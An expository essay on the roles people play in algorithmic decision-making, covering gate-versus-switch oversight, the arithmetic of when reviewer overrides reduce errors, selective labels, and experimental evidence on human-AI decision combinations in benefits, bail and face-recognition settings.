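# Human roles in algorithmic decision-making: correcting errors, giving reasons, and the rights of people affected

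## Automated decisions and the people involved in them

An automated decision is a decision that a program makes about a person without any human judgment that could change it. Banks, employers, courts and welfare agencies use programs to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a benefit, and some let the program decide alone. More often a person remains involved, who may sign each result, watch for bad ones, or give the result to the person affected. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or involvement in them. They also criticize policymakers for rarely saying what they want the person in the process to do.

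The omission matters because she might be there to catch the program's mistakes, or to tell the people affected why the decision is right, and these jobs require different powers and information. Three terms help distinguish them. The decision-subject is the person the decision concerns. A reviewer checks a program's output in a particular case, before or after it takes effect. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces that output with a different one.

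### How a program decides about a person

Many of these programs use data about a person to compute a score, a single number that summarizes the data for a yes-or-no question. A separate step then turns the score into an outcome. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, distinguishes predicting the chance of rain tomorrow from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The decision step usually applies a threshold to the score. When the score is a probability, the threshold is often 0.5, as *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* notes, though the data do not require that value.

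A benefits agency might run a program that decides 10,000 claims a year. The program uses each application and the agency's records to estimate the probability that the claimant qualifies. The agency pays if the probability is at least 0.5 and refuses otherwise. In 500 cases, it pays someone who does not qualify or refuses someone who does. One claimant scores 0.46 and receives a letter of refusal. She cannot tell whether her case is one of the 500 errors. If the agency had set the threshold at 0.4, it would have paid her and everyone else who scored between 0.4 and 0.5, including some who do not qualify. Her refusal therefore depended partly on a threshold that someone chose before she applied.

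An agency may not know how many errors it makes. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess welfare claims, and found that nobody tracked error metrics. In its impact assessment, the municipality conceded that errors happen but called them "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

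Avola also differs from the imagined program in applying legal rules that people wrote into software by hand. Other programs learn to copy the judgments people made in past cases, as essay-grading software does, or search old records for patterns that predict something the institution cares about, such as whether a borrower will repay. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, separates these forms of automation because they go wrong in different ways. With hand-written rules, a programmer may misread the policy or fill a gap in it by guessing, and the software has no field for a fact that nobody foresaw. In the chapter's example, a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided caregiver had a field for foot problems, and the assessor entered none for one person because that person was an amputee.

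Agencies also differ in how much they leave to programs. Since about 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a program called the Advances Model to estimate which new claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, could be fraudulent. Staff review claims that score above a threshold, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. In Scotland, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, a program decides without human intervention only where the outcome favours the claimant. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (2025) counted 33 processes in which it used automated decisions. It uses them to grant a winter heating payment, for example, but not to detect fraud.

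Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a program called MIDAS to flag people for fraud and send them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that went unread. If no answer came, the program charged them with fraud and began to take money from their tax refunds and wages, without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed, and the error rate with review was still high. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud.

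### Gates and switches

Writers disagree about what it means for a person to be "in the loop" or "on the loop" of an automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a person as in the loop if she approves each decision, on the loop if she monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and over the loop if she sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses "out of the loop" for systems that run without human input and "in command" for people who determine a system's functioning at a high level. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, including people whom others would describe as on the loop.

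Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish humans "in the loop" from humans "on the loop" with a causal test instead of a spatial picture. A human in the loop is someone whose contribution is necessary before any decision can be issued. A human on the loop can stop or change decisions that would otherwise be issued without her. They compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. One can tell which role a person has by considering what would happen if she were absent.

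Whether an officer is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens when she does nothing. She is in the loop if the benefits agency requires her to sign every outcome before the letter goes out. If she falls ill, claims pile up and nobody hears anything. She is on the loop if she only has a power of veto, and the program's letters go out after five days unless she stops them. Her illness would then let all the letters go out, including the wrong ones. A refused claimant might get the same letter on the same day under either arrangement, and could not tell from it which one the agency uses.

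Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, and that an influential older scale of automation misses it. On that scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and a computer at level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale treats the move from 5 to 6 as one more increase in machine authority. By the causal test, the move changes the kind of role the human has, because the computer no longer needs approval to act and the human can only stop it.

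An officer with a veto may read the claimant's file, agree with the refusal and let the letter go out. Her reading makes no causal difference to that letter, which would have gone out anyway, but she would have stopped a defective one, and Baum and Laux count such watchfulness as a large part of good oversight. If the agency holds the letter until she ticks a box marked "seen", however, her tick is necessary to the outcome, even if it has become routine. An officer who uses her veto also becomes necessary to the outcome that results, so in that one case she looks just like an officer in the loop. The two differ only across the whole run of claims, where an officer in the loop is necessary to all 10,000 outcomes and an officer on the loop only to those she alters.

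The answer also depends on which process is meant, as Baum and Laux concede. An officer who reads the program's score and then decides the claim herself is in the loop for the claim decision but plays no part in producing the score.

People on the loop can intervene at different times. In synchronous oversight, they act before an outcome takes effect, as in a weekly check of a batch of letters that the agency has not yet sent. In asynchronous oversight, they review past decisions and adjust the system, for instance by moving the threshold after reading a month of refusals. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, adopts this taxonomy and classes its own setting, which has periodic reviews, as asynchronous. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits in advance and revise them as they see how the system behaves. Scotland's rule that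 a program may decide alone only in the claimant's favour would count as anticipatory, provided officials revisit it.

An ordinary appeal fits none of these modes well. The refused claimant who appeals three weeks later wants a reviewer to change her own result after it has taken effect, but Baum and Laux's asynchronous reviewer changes only how later cases are decided. Their definitions allow, but do not require, treating a decision as unfinished until the time for appeal has run out.

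Their taxonomy separately classifies how the person thinks. In what they call a complementary arrangement, she could in principle have reached the same judgment without the program. For example, the officer reads the claimant's bank statements, forms a view, and compares it with the score. In a hybrid arrangement, her judgment could not have the same content without the program. This might become true of an officer who has worked with the scores for so long that she sees claimants in the program's categories. Either officer could be in the loop or on it. The distinction matters most for catching errors, because an officer's check is less useful the more her judgment depends on the program she is checking.

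None of this measures how useful the person is. Over 250 working days, 10,000 claims come to 40 a day, which gives a single officer about twelve minutes for each, with two wrong outcomes on an average day. If she signs all forty unread she is still in the loop, since nothing issues without her signature. Baum and Laux therefore keep the title of "human overseer" for someone on the loop who has systematic preparation for monitoring the system, and who can intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. (Lawyers have a standard of their own, "meaningful human involvement", which a reviewer must meet if a decision is not to count as solely automated.)

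*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats user and overseer as roles that one person can combine. A radiologist, for example, might override a diagnostic program's wrong outputs and also report the pattern of errors to others. Baum and Laux accept this but regard it as a design problem, because someone who has to act for the process to run is part of it and may lose the distance she needs to judge it. She is then more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a program's output despite other available evidence against it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level or designing the system to make disagreements visible.

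### Nine things a person might be there to do

A person's position leaves open what she is for. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, a list they offer as illustrative:

- Corrective: she makes outcomes more accurate, better suited to the case or less biased.
- Resilience: she takes over, or shuts the system down, when it fails.
- Justificatory: she supplies reasons for the decision, which makes it more legitimate.
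- Dignitary: she protects the dignity of the people whom the decision affects.
- Accountability: she bears the liability or the blame.
- Stand-in: she is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: she slows the process down.
- Warm body: she keeps a job that would otherwise go to the machine.
- Interface: she helps users deal with the system.

One person often fills several of these roles at once, and the official reason for involving a person can hide another. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to correct the machine's errors.

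Most of the argument about the people involved in automated decisions concerns whether they correct errors and whether they give reasons (the justificatory role). Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, found that commentators had concentrated on whether humans improve the results of decisions and whether they serve values other than accuracy, such as legitimacy and dignity. The textbook chapter on legitimacy draws a similar distinction in discussing institutions. It argues that programs mostly take over the work of bureaucracies, whose decisions people expect to be both well executed and well justified. Following the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, it explains that decisions can be arbitrary because officials apply the rules inconsistently or because the rules have no good basis. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers may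 do so with perfect consistency, but the runners can still object to the rule itself, and checking the colours more carefully will not answer that objection.

Most of the other human roles either serve someone other than the decision-subject or depend on correcting errors and giving reasons. Keeping a caseworker in her job benefits the caseworker. On Crootof and colleagues' account, it is fair to hold her responsible for an outcome if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision, and she needs the same things to correct errors. Dignity is harder to classify. The weaker argument is that a human protects dignity by fitting the decision to the individual or hearing her objections, which again involves correction and reason-giving. The stronger argument is that a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, whatever she does. Neither correction nor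 reason-giving accounts for that kind of respect, which is one source of the proposed right to a human decision.

### Correcting without reasons, and reasons without correcting

According to Crootof and colleagues, a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone who is there to justify it needs insight into how the program reached it but does not need the power to change it.

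In the benefits agency, correcting a decision and explaining it can happen separately. An officer in the back office notices that the program has counted a one-off payment to the refused claimant as a monthly wage. She overrides the refusal and the agency pays the claimant, who never learns why she was refused or why the decision was reversed. An officer at the front desk can open the whole file, show a claimant which record counted against her and defend the rule behind it, but has no authority to change anything. If the record is wrong, the claimant leaves understanding the mistake, but it remains uncorrected.

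*Strange Loops* gives the real example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who tells a driver that he cannot register his car because his insurance card is digital and the rules call for paper. The clerk has no authority to make an exception, though it looks as though a good enough plea might work. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use the case to show that a human can appear to be in the loop when nobody there has discretion. The case also shows that a reason can explain a decision without justifying it. The clerk has given an explanation, which says what produced the decision. A justification would say why the decision is right or permissible under the standards that apply to it, so it would have to include why the office may insist on paper. If the clerk made up a plausible purpose on the spot, that would be a rationalisation, a stated reason that did not lead to the decision.

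Correcting errors and giving reasons also have different measures of success. If reviewers corrected all 500 of the agency's errors, the claimants it rightly refused would still understand their refusals no better. Explaining every decision well would not by itself correct any of the errors, but it would enable some claimants to object, and an objection can lead to a correction if it reaches someone with the power to override the decision. Much of the case for rights to an explanation and to contest a decision depends on explanations leading to corrections in this way.

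Correcting errors and giving reasons sometimes conflict. Avola's official description gives the caseworker the final say, but a legal adviser who took part in the Dutch workshops pointed out that the description could not convey the conditions under which caseworkers use the program. de Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers might have too little time to disagree with it, and might have to justify each departure from its recommendation in writing for quality-assurance staff to check. If so, a tired caseworker could avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the program. The municipality would also be asking for reasons mainly from caseworkers who override the program, and those reasons would go to their colleagues, not to the claimant.

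The word "corrective" can cause confusion because the two accounts use it differently. Baum and Laux use it for a causal position, in which the person stands outside a process that would run without her and can change its outcome. Crootof and colleagues use it for the purpose of improving outcomes. An officer who must sign every claim, and whom the agency put there to catch mistakes, has a corrective purpose but holds what Baum and Laux call a constitutive position. An officer who is given a veto only so that there is someone to blame holds a corrective position without a corrective purpose. The terms are clearest if "corrective role" refers only to the purpose and the position is described as "on the loop".

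## Error correction: what it requires of a reviewer

To improve outcomes, a reviewer needs something the program lacked, such as a document, a fact about the claimant or a view of many cases at once. Crootof and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correction: fixing a plain error, fitting a decision to an unusual case and countering a bias. What the reviewer needs depends on which kind she is making. She can also do harm by changing a decision that was right.

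### Three kinds of correction

The simplest errors are factual, as when a clerk mistypes the wage from a claimant's pay stub and the program computes the wrong benefit. A reviewer will find the mistake by comparing the stub with the entry. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways of catching payment errors in SNAP, the American food benefit. He separates errors that leave a trace in the file from errors that leave none, such as when an applicant never mentions the wages from a job. To find the second kind, a reviewer has to look outside the file. The state auditors who measure SNAP errors re-interview recipients and collect new information, which takes far longer than reading a form.

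In other cases every entry is true and the output is still wrong for the person. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if she needs one. The assumption fails for a practising Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood. Her physician must know about her refusal, and also that the estimate depends on transfusion. If he knew only the first, he would have no reason to doubt the number. This kind of correction is easy to overdo. Everyone's circumstances are unusual in some way, and a reviewer who adjusts every case gives up the consistency of a general rule and perhaps the accuracy of a good program. (Whether a person has a right to such an adjustment is a separate question.)

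Crootof and colleagues give face recognition as an example of bias. They describe it as less accurate for Black women than for White men, though the study they cite tested software that classifies faces by gender. An officer who checks a match may notice that the two photographs show different women, but she cannot learn from a few matches how often the system fails for each group. Suppose 1,000 of the benefits agency's 10,000 claims come from seasonal workers, and the program gets 100 of those wrong and 400 of the other 9,000. A reviewer who reads forty claims a day sees about four from seasonal workers, and finds an error in one of those every two or three days. Unless she keeps a tally, she is unlikely to notice that the program's error rate for seasonal workers is more than twice its rate for everyone else.

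*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats fairness between groups as a matter for "systemic" oversight, which uses data from many cases over days or weeks. People can miss even a general decline in quality when they see it case by case. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with a diagnostic system that became less reliable during the experiment. Only 12.5 per cent reported noticing the decline, rising to 37.5 per cent when the researchers asked directly about changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that a reviewer looking for bias also needs a standard of fairness. Equal approval rates and equal error rates are different standards, and a program can meet one while failing the other.

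### When review reduces errors

The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, reads "effective" oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". For errors, a little arithmetic gives the condition. Let e be the share of the program's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer fixes, and f the share of right outputs that she spoils. Out of N cases, she removes ecN errors and adds (1 − e)fN new ones. Errors therefore fall only if

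ec > (1 − e)f

or, put as a ratio, only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. The agency's program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, so the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, which is 19. The reviewer must be more than 19 times likelier to change a wrong output than a right one.

When a decision is a plain yes or no, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. If an agency's algorithm produces 500 wrong outputs and 9,500 right ones in a year, a reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and spoils 4 per cent of the right ones removes 300 errors but adds 380. The agency ends the year with 580 errors, even though she is 15 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. Only 44 per cent of her 680 overrides were right.

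The reviewer could instead ignore the program's output and decide every claim from scratch. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the program said, the agency gets 1,000 errors. To improve on the program this way, she would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time, which means being better than the program at the whole job.

Catching a lot of errors is poor evidence that a reviewer helps. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) illustrates this with language models in place of people. The model that reviewed its own answers caught the largest share of errors but brought no significant gain in accuracy, because it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but brought the only significant gain. The self-reviewer did little damage mainly because the model that received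 its objections ignored 83 per cent of the mistaken ones.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies the same accounting to language models that answer mathematics questions. It also counts overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, which cannot happen in a yes-or-no decision. A benefits officer who changes a payment from one wrong amount to another does not change the number of errors, though the claimant may be better or worse off.

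The reviewer's two rates are linked. Langer and colleagues borrow a distinction from signal detection theory between sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily she reports an error on given evidence. If she only becomes more suspicious, she fixes more wrong outputs but also spoils more right ones. If the agency lets her override only when she can point to a document, both rates drop. If they drop to 45 per cent and 1 per cent, she removes 225 errors and adds 95, and the total falls to 370, although she catches fewer errors than before.

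A stricter rule can also prevent most corrections. Ma and Zhang replaced a model's original answer when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the attempts were computer programs written by the model, raising the requirement from five to six removed all the newly introduced errors (0.67 per 100 questions) and only reduced corrections from 2.81 per 100 to 2.59. When the attempts came from a second, more accurate model, raising it from five to eight reduced corrections from 9.04 per 100 to 0.52.

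### Choosing which cases to review

The ratio of 19 applies to a reviewer who reads every claim. Suppose the agency can pick out 1,000 claims that contain 300 of the 500 errors, perhaps because their scores lie near the threshold or their documents conflict. The program is wrong on 30 per cent of these claims, so the required ratio falls to 7/3. The reviewer who previously added more errors than they removed now removes 180 and adds 28, reducing the total from 500 to 348.

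She also has ten times as long for each claim, about two hours instead of twelve minutes. The flagged claims may be harder to judge than the rest, so her old rates may not apply. But if she still fixes 60 per cent of the errors in this group, she can spoil up to about a quarter of the right outputs before review introduces more errors than it removes. She cannot correct the 200 errors among the 9,000 unflagged claims.

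Chohlas-Wood compares two ways of selecting cases. A statistical risk score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, which the reviewer then has to find. A language model could instead read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the pay stub. In his simulation, reviewers combine the two methods by checking all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searching the unflagged cases in order of risk. Under his main assumptions, review by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as the combination in the typical state where both reached the federal target for payment errors. Flags alone brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below the target, compared with 26 for the combination, partly because some errors leave no trace in the file.

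The size of the saving depends on his assumptions. In the simulation, four in five flags point to real errors, and reviewers are more likely to correct an error if it is flagged. Checking a flag takes five minutes, while an ordinary search of one part of a case takes ten. He varied these figures, and the combination still produced a saving with most of the values he tried. But he also assumed that reviewers dismiss every false flag and never change a right decision to a wrong one, so f is zero and review cannot increase errors. Real reviewers may sometimes believe a false flag and change a correct payment.

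### Wrongful refusals and wrongful awards

So far every error has counted the same. A wrongful refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful award costs the agency some money. Suppose the program refuses 4,000 claims, 300 of them wrongly, and pays 6,000, 200 of them wrongly. Suppose also that the agency regards a wrongful refusal as five times as bad as a wrongful award. The table gives the results for the reviewer who fixes 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and spoils 4 per cent of the right ones.

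| | Program alone | She reviews all claims | She reviews refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful refusals | 300 | 352 | 120 |
| Wrongful awards | 200 | 228 | 348 |
| All errors | 500 | 580 | 468 |
| Errors weighted 5 to 1 | 1,700 | 1,988 | 948 |

Reviewing only the refusals helps even without the weighting, because errors are more common among them. With the weighting, the ratio she needs among refusals drops from about 12 to about 2.5. Among awards it rises from 29 to 145, because wrongly cancelling an award does five times as much harm as rightly cancelling one prevents. On these numbers, the agency should let her overturn refusals but not awards, which resembles Scotland's rule that a program may decide by itself only in the claimant's favour.

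The agency could also lower its threshold, which needs no reviewer. If the scores are accurate probabilities and a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, the agency should pay anyone whose chance of qualifying is above one in six. A reviewer who keeps overturning refusals just below the threshold may be compensating for a threshold that is too high.

### When nobody can check the answer

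To correct errors, a reviewer must be able to tell a wrong output from a right one. In many decisions, people disagree about what the right answer is, or the institution measures something else because it is easier. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, discuss a program that selected patients for extra care. Judged by later healthcare costs, its scores looked equally accurate across racial groups. But Black patients incurred lower costs than White patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to getting care, and more direct measures of need showed large racial disparities. If a nurse had moved sicker Black patients up the list, she would have corrected errors as measured by need but introduced them as measured by cost.

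Using re-arrest to measure reoffending raises the same difficulty, since re-arrest depends partly on where the police patrol. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds under several imperfect measures, and under different assumptions about how each relates to the outcome that matters. Agreement would be reassuring, though several measures can share a bias.

Sometimes a decision has a clear right answer, but it can be observed only for some people. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends. If its reviewer overturns a refusal, the bank eventually finds out whether she was right, but if she overturns an approval or lets a refusal stand, it never does. The bank can count the loans she should not have granted but not the good borrowers she turned away, so a reviewer who wants a clean record has a reason to refuse.

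Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The obvious fix is to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved from approved applicants with similar records, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the person who decided may have seen information missing from the records. A loan officer may have interviewed two applicants with identical files and approved the more convincing one, whose repayments then reveal little about how the other would have repaid. Missing outcomes also make bias harder to check. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a lender can compare approval rates between groups without knowing any outcomes, but fairness standards that depend on who would have repaid need the missing data. In medicine, where a treatment decision can prevent anyone from observing whether a patient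 would have recovered, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) relies instead on experts' guesses, which it acknowledges are imperfect.

Errors in benefit decisions are easier to identify, because investigators can establish a claimant's eligibility after a refusal as well as after an award, provided they examine both. Chohlas-Wood's simulation used SNAP audits that sample households receiving benefits. Families wrongly refused altogether are missing from that data, so the simulation cannot show whether review would reduce wrongful refusals.

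A randomized trial gets around part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a program's risk assessment in randomly selected cases. Nobody can know the judge's error rate, because there is no way to tell how many people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. But researchers can use the trial to estimate the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the assessment.

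To see why, suppose a trial has 1,000 arrestees in each half. An unknown number G would behave well if released without bail, and random assignment makes G about the same in both halves. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700 people, of whom 560 behave well and 140 do not. The judge's errors are the 140, plus the G − 560 people who got bail needlessly. With the assessment, the judge releases 720, of whom 590 behave well and 130 do not, so the errors are 130 plus G − 590. G cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other, so the assessment prevented 40 errors, whatever G is. The method assumes that the assessment affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. A bank could test a reviewer the same way by sending her a random half of its program's decisions.

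### Corrections that defeat the policy

A reviewer can be right about every case she changes and still defeat the program's purpose. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service whose leaders choose a program to serve social goals, while caseworkers make the final decisions about who gets help such as training. Suppose the leaders want more training to go to a group that employers have long passed over. A caseworker who knows the local labour market predicts that people in this group will seldom find work afterwards, so she gives their training places to others. Her predictions may be excellent, but acting on them across thousands of cases restores the pattern that the leaders wanted to change.

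Tschiatschek and colleagues tested the idea on a standard dataset of Boston house prices. They trained a program to sort areas into high and low value while limiting how much its decisions depended on two attributes, the proportion of Black residents and the property tax rate. Then they replaced randomly chosen outputs with the answer in the data, as a reviewer with perfect knowledge of past outcomes might. The more outputs they corrected, the more the decisions depended on those attributes. In a further test on unseen data, such corrections raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.55 but worsened the score for the proportion of Black residents from 6.65 to 7.99.

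This result is more an illustration than a measurement, because the reviewers were simulated, the margins of error in the second test were wide, and an accuracy of 0.45 is worse than random guessing when about half the areas count as high value. The logical point holds regardless of the numbers. Measured against past outcomes, this reviewer never changes a correct output to a wrong one, so she meets the override condition at any error rate. The value of the condition therefore depends on the standard used to count errors.

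Limiting how often a reviewer may override decisions does not stop her from substituting her own priorities for the policy's. Tschiatschek and colleagues found that quite different weightings of the two fairness goals changed no more than 1 per cent of decisions, so a reviewer allowed to change just 1 per cent could in effect impose her own weighting. They conclude that reviewers need to know the policy's goals and how decisions are going elsewhere, since caseworkers in different districts can each pursue a goal locally and miss it overall. They also hold that only the leaders should set the long-term goals. That is reasonable when the policy is lawful and someone accountable chose it. If it is neither, a caseworker who resists it may be the only person protecting the claimants, yet a log of her overrides will look much like that of a caseworker resisting a legitimate policy.

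### Why better programs are harder to review

When a program is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, a reviewer reduces total errors only if the share of wrong outputs she corrects is more than 19 times the share of right outputs she spoils. The required ratio rises to 99 at an error rate of 1 per cent and to 999 at 0.1 per cent. A reviewer who spoils 4 per cent of right outputs cannot reduce errors if the program is wrong in fewer than about 3.8 per cent of cases, even if she catches every mistake.

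The reviewer's own error rates may also get worse, because the errors that remain tend to be the difficult ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that commercial face-recognition programs had scored as similar. A stricter threshold lets fewer false matches through, but the faces in those matches look more alike. Volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that only the loosest setting would let through, and 21 per cent of those that could pass a much stricter one. They also failed to accept a third of the true matches. At those rates, review would reduce total errors only if more than about 27 per cent of the matches were false at the loose setting, and about 29 per cent at the strict one.

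Real reviewers probably reject fewer true matches than the participants in this study did. The researchers chose the true pairs with the lowest scores, counted "not sure" as a rejection, and showed three false pairs for every true one, which may have made participants suspicious. A police force might also accept many wrongly rejected matches to avoid one wrongful arrest. Even so, a reviewer who catches about four in five false matches can increase the total number of errors.

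According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the best level of reliance. Expertise does not reliably solve this problem, because many of these systems are meant to decide better than human experts, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes. An expert who works from the same file as such a program will often be wrong when she disagrees with it. She is in a stronger position when she has evidence the program lacked. For example, an officer who telephones a claimant and learns that last month's payment was a one-off can correct a decision that treated it as recurring, however accurate the program has become for everyone else.

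## Evidence on how well people correct algorithms

Experimenters usually study correction by showing people a program's output and letting them make the final decision. They can compare the results with those of people working unaided, which shows whether the program helps staff, or with those of the program alone, which shows whether staff improve on the program. An agency needs the second comparison to judge whether its reviewers are serving their purpose. The two comparisons often give opposite results.

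### Caseworkers and court reviewers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the share of correct ones anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

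The control group, which received no suggestions, got 49 per cent of the questions right. Caseworkers with suggestions averaged 70 per cent, and those given the most accurate suggestions, at least 96 per cent of which were correct, averaged 76 per cent. They would have scored at least 96 per cent by copying every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct got only 65 per cent right.

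The researchers also looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Without any suggestion, caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent and a wrong one lowered it to 18.5. So caseworkers corrected 18.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions and replaced 27 per cent of the right ones with wrong answers. At those rates, their involvement would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 59 per cent of the time. These were unusually hard questions, and a caseworker on the job could have checked the policy manual, but she would first have to suspect an error. The caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was, and the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

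Court reviewers did better with a tool that cited its evidence. A court grants a default judgment when the person being sued, often over a debt, never responds, so nobody on the other side points out defects in the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked such claims with and without an AI assistant, using 204 paired results. Aided reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24 to 34 per cent faster, depending on the legal requirement they were checking. In one category of major errors, correct rejections rose by 33 points. Citations may explain some of the improvement, since a reviewer can check a cited passage quickly. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding them to benefits chatbots for the same reason. The gains are relative to unaided reviewers, however, so they show only that the assistant helped people.

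### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the program alone and the two together. People with a program did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the program, by 0.23. The shortfall was 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options, as in most of the decisions that agencies automate. For tasks such as writing, the combination did better than the best of either alone by 0.19, though that could be chance.

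The result depended heavily on whether people or the program performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the program did, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the program 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

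Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion over the program's. An agency that adopts a program because it outperforms the staff puts its reviewers in the situation where people did worst. Results did not differ significantly by type of participant, though the studies variously tested doctors, students and online workers. Results varied widely around the averages, which come from laboratory tasks that researchers chose and in which participants seldom had evidence of their own.

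Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant had little chance to learn. Participants typically worked through about thirty cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12. Without feedback they did worse by 0.17, though neither figure differs clearly from zero.

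Feedback seemed to matter most when the program also explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, people and the program together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (by 0.30), but that estimate is based on only 24 comparisons and is very uncertain. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that explanations by themselves add little to a program's advice, and that the studies with the largest gains tended to have weaker methods.

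### Adjusting a forecast

People can do harm by intervening in algorithmic decisions, although much of the worry about reviewers concerns rubber-stamping. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, over half of them students at a technical university, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose between a recommendation from a statistical model and one from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some participants had to accept the recommendation as their final answer, while the others could change it.

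Letting participants change the model's recommendations increased how often they chose to use it from 66 to 73 per cent, but made the final predictions slightly less accurate. Those predictions missed the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when nobody could intervene. Participants adjusted 63 per cent of the recommendations. They were a little less likely to adjust the worst quarter, which missed by 26 points or more, and made smaller changes when they did.

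The experiment's design may explain that last finding. Large errors usually occurred when a pupil had done much better or worse than the profile suggested. Participants had only the profile, so they could not identify these cases, and most of their adjustments were guesses. The loss of accuracy was small, and an organization might accept it if its staff would otherwise refuse to use a better program. There was no such benefit in this experiment, because the human recommendations were as good as the model's.

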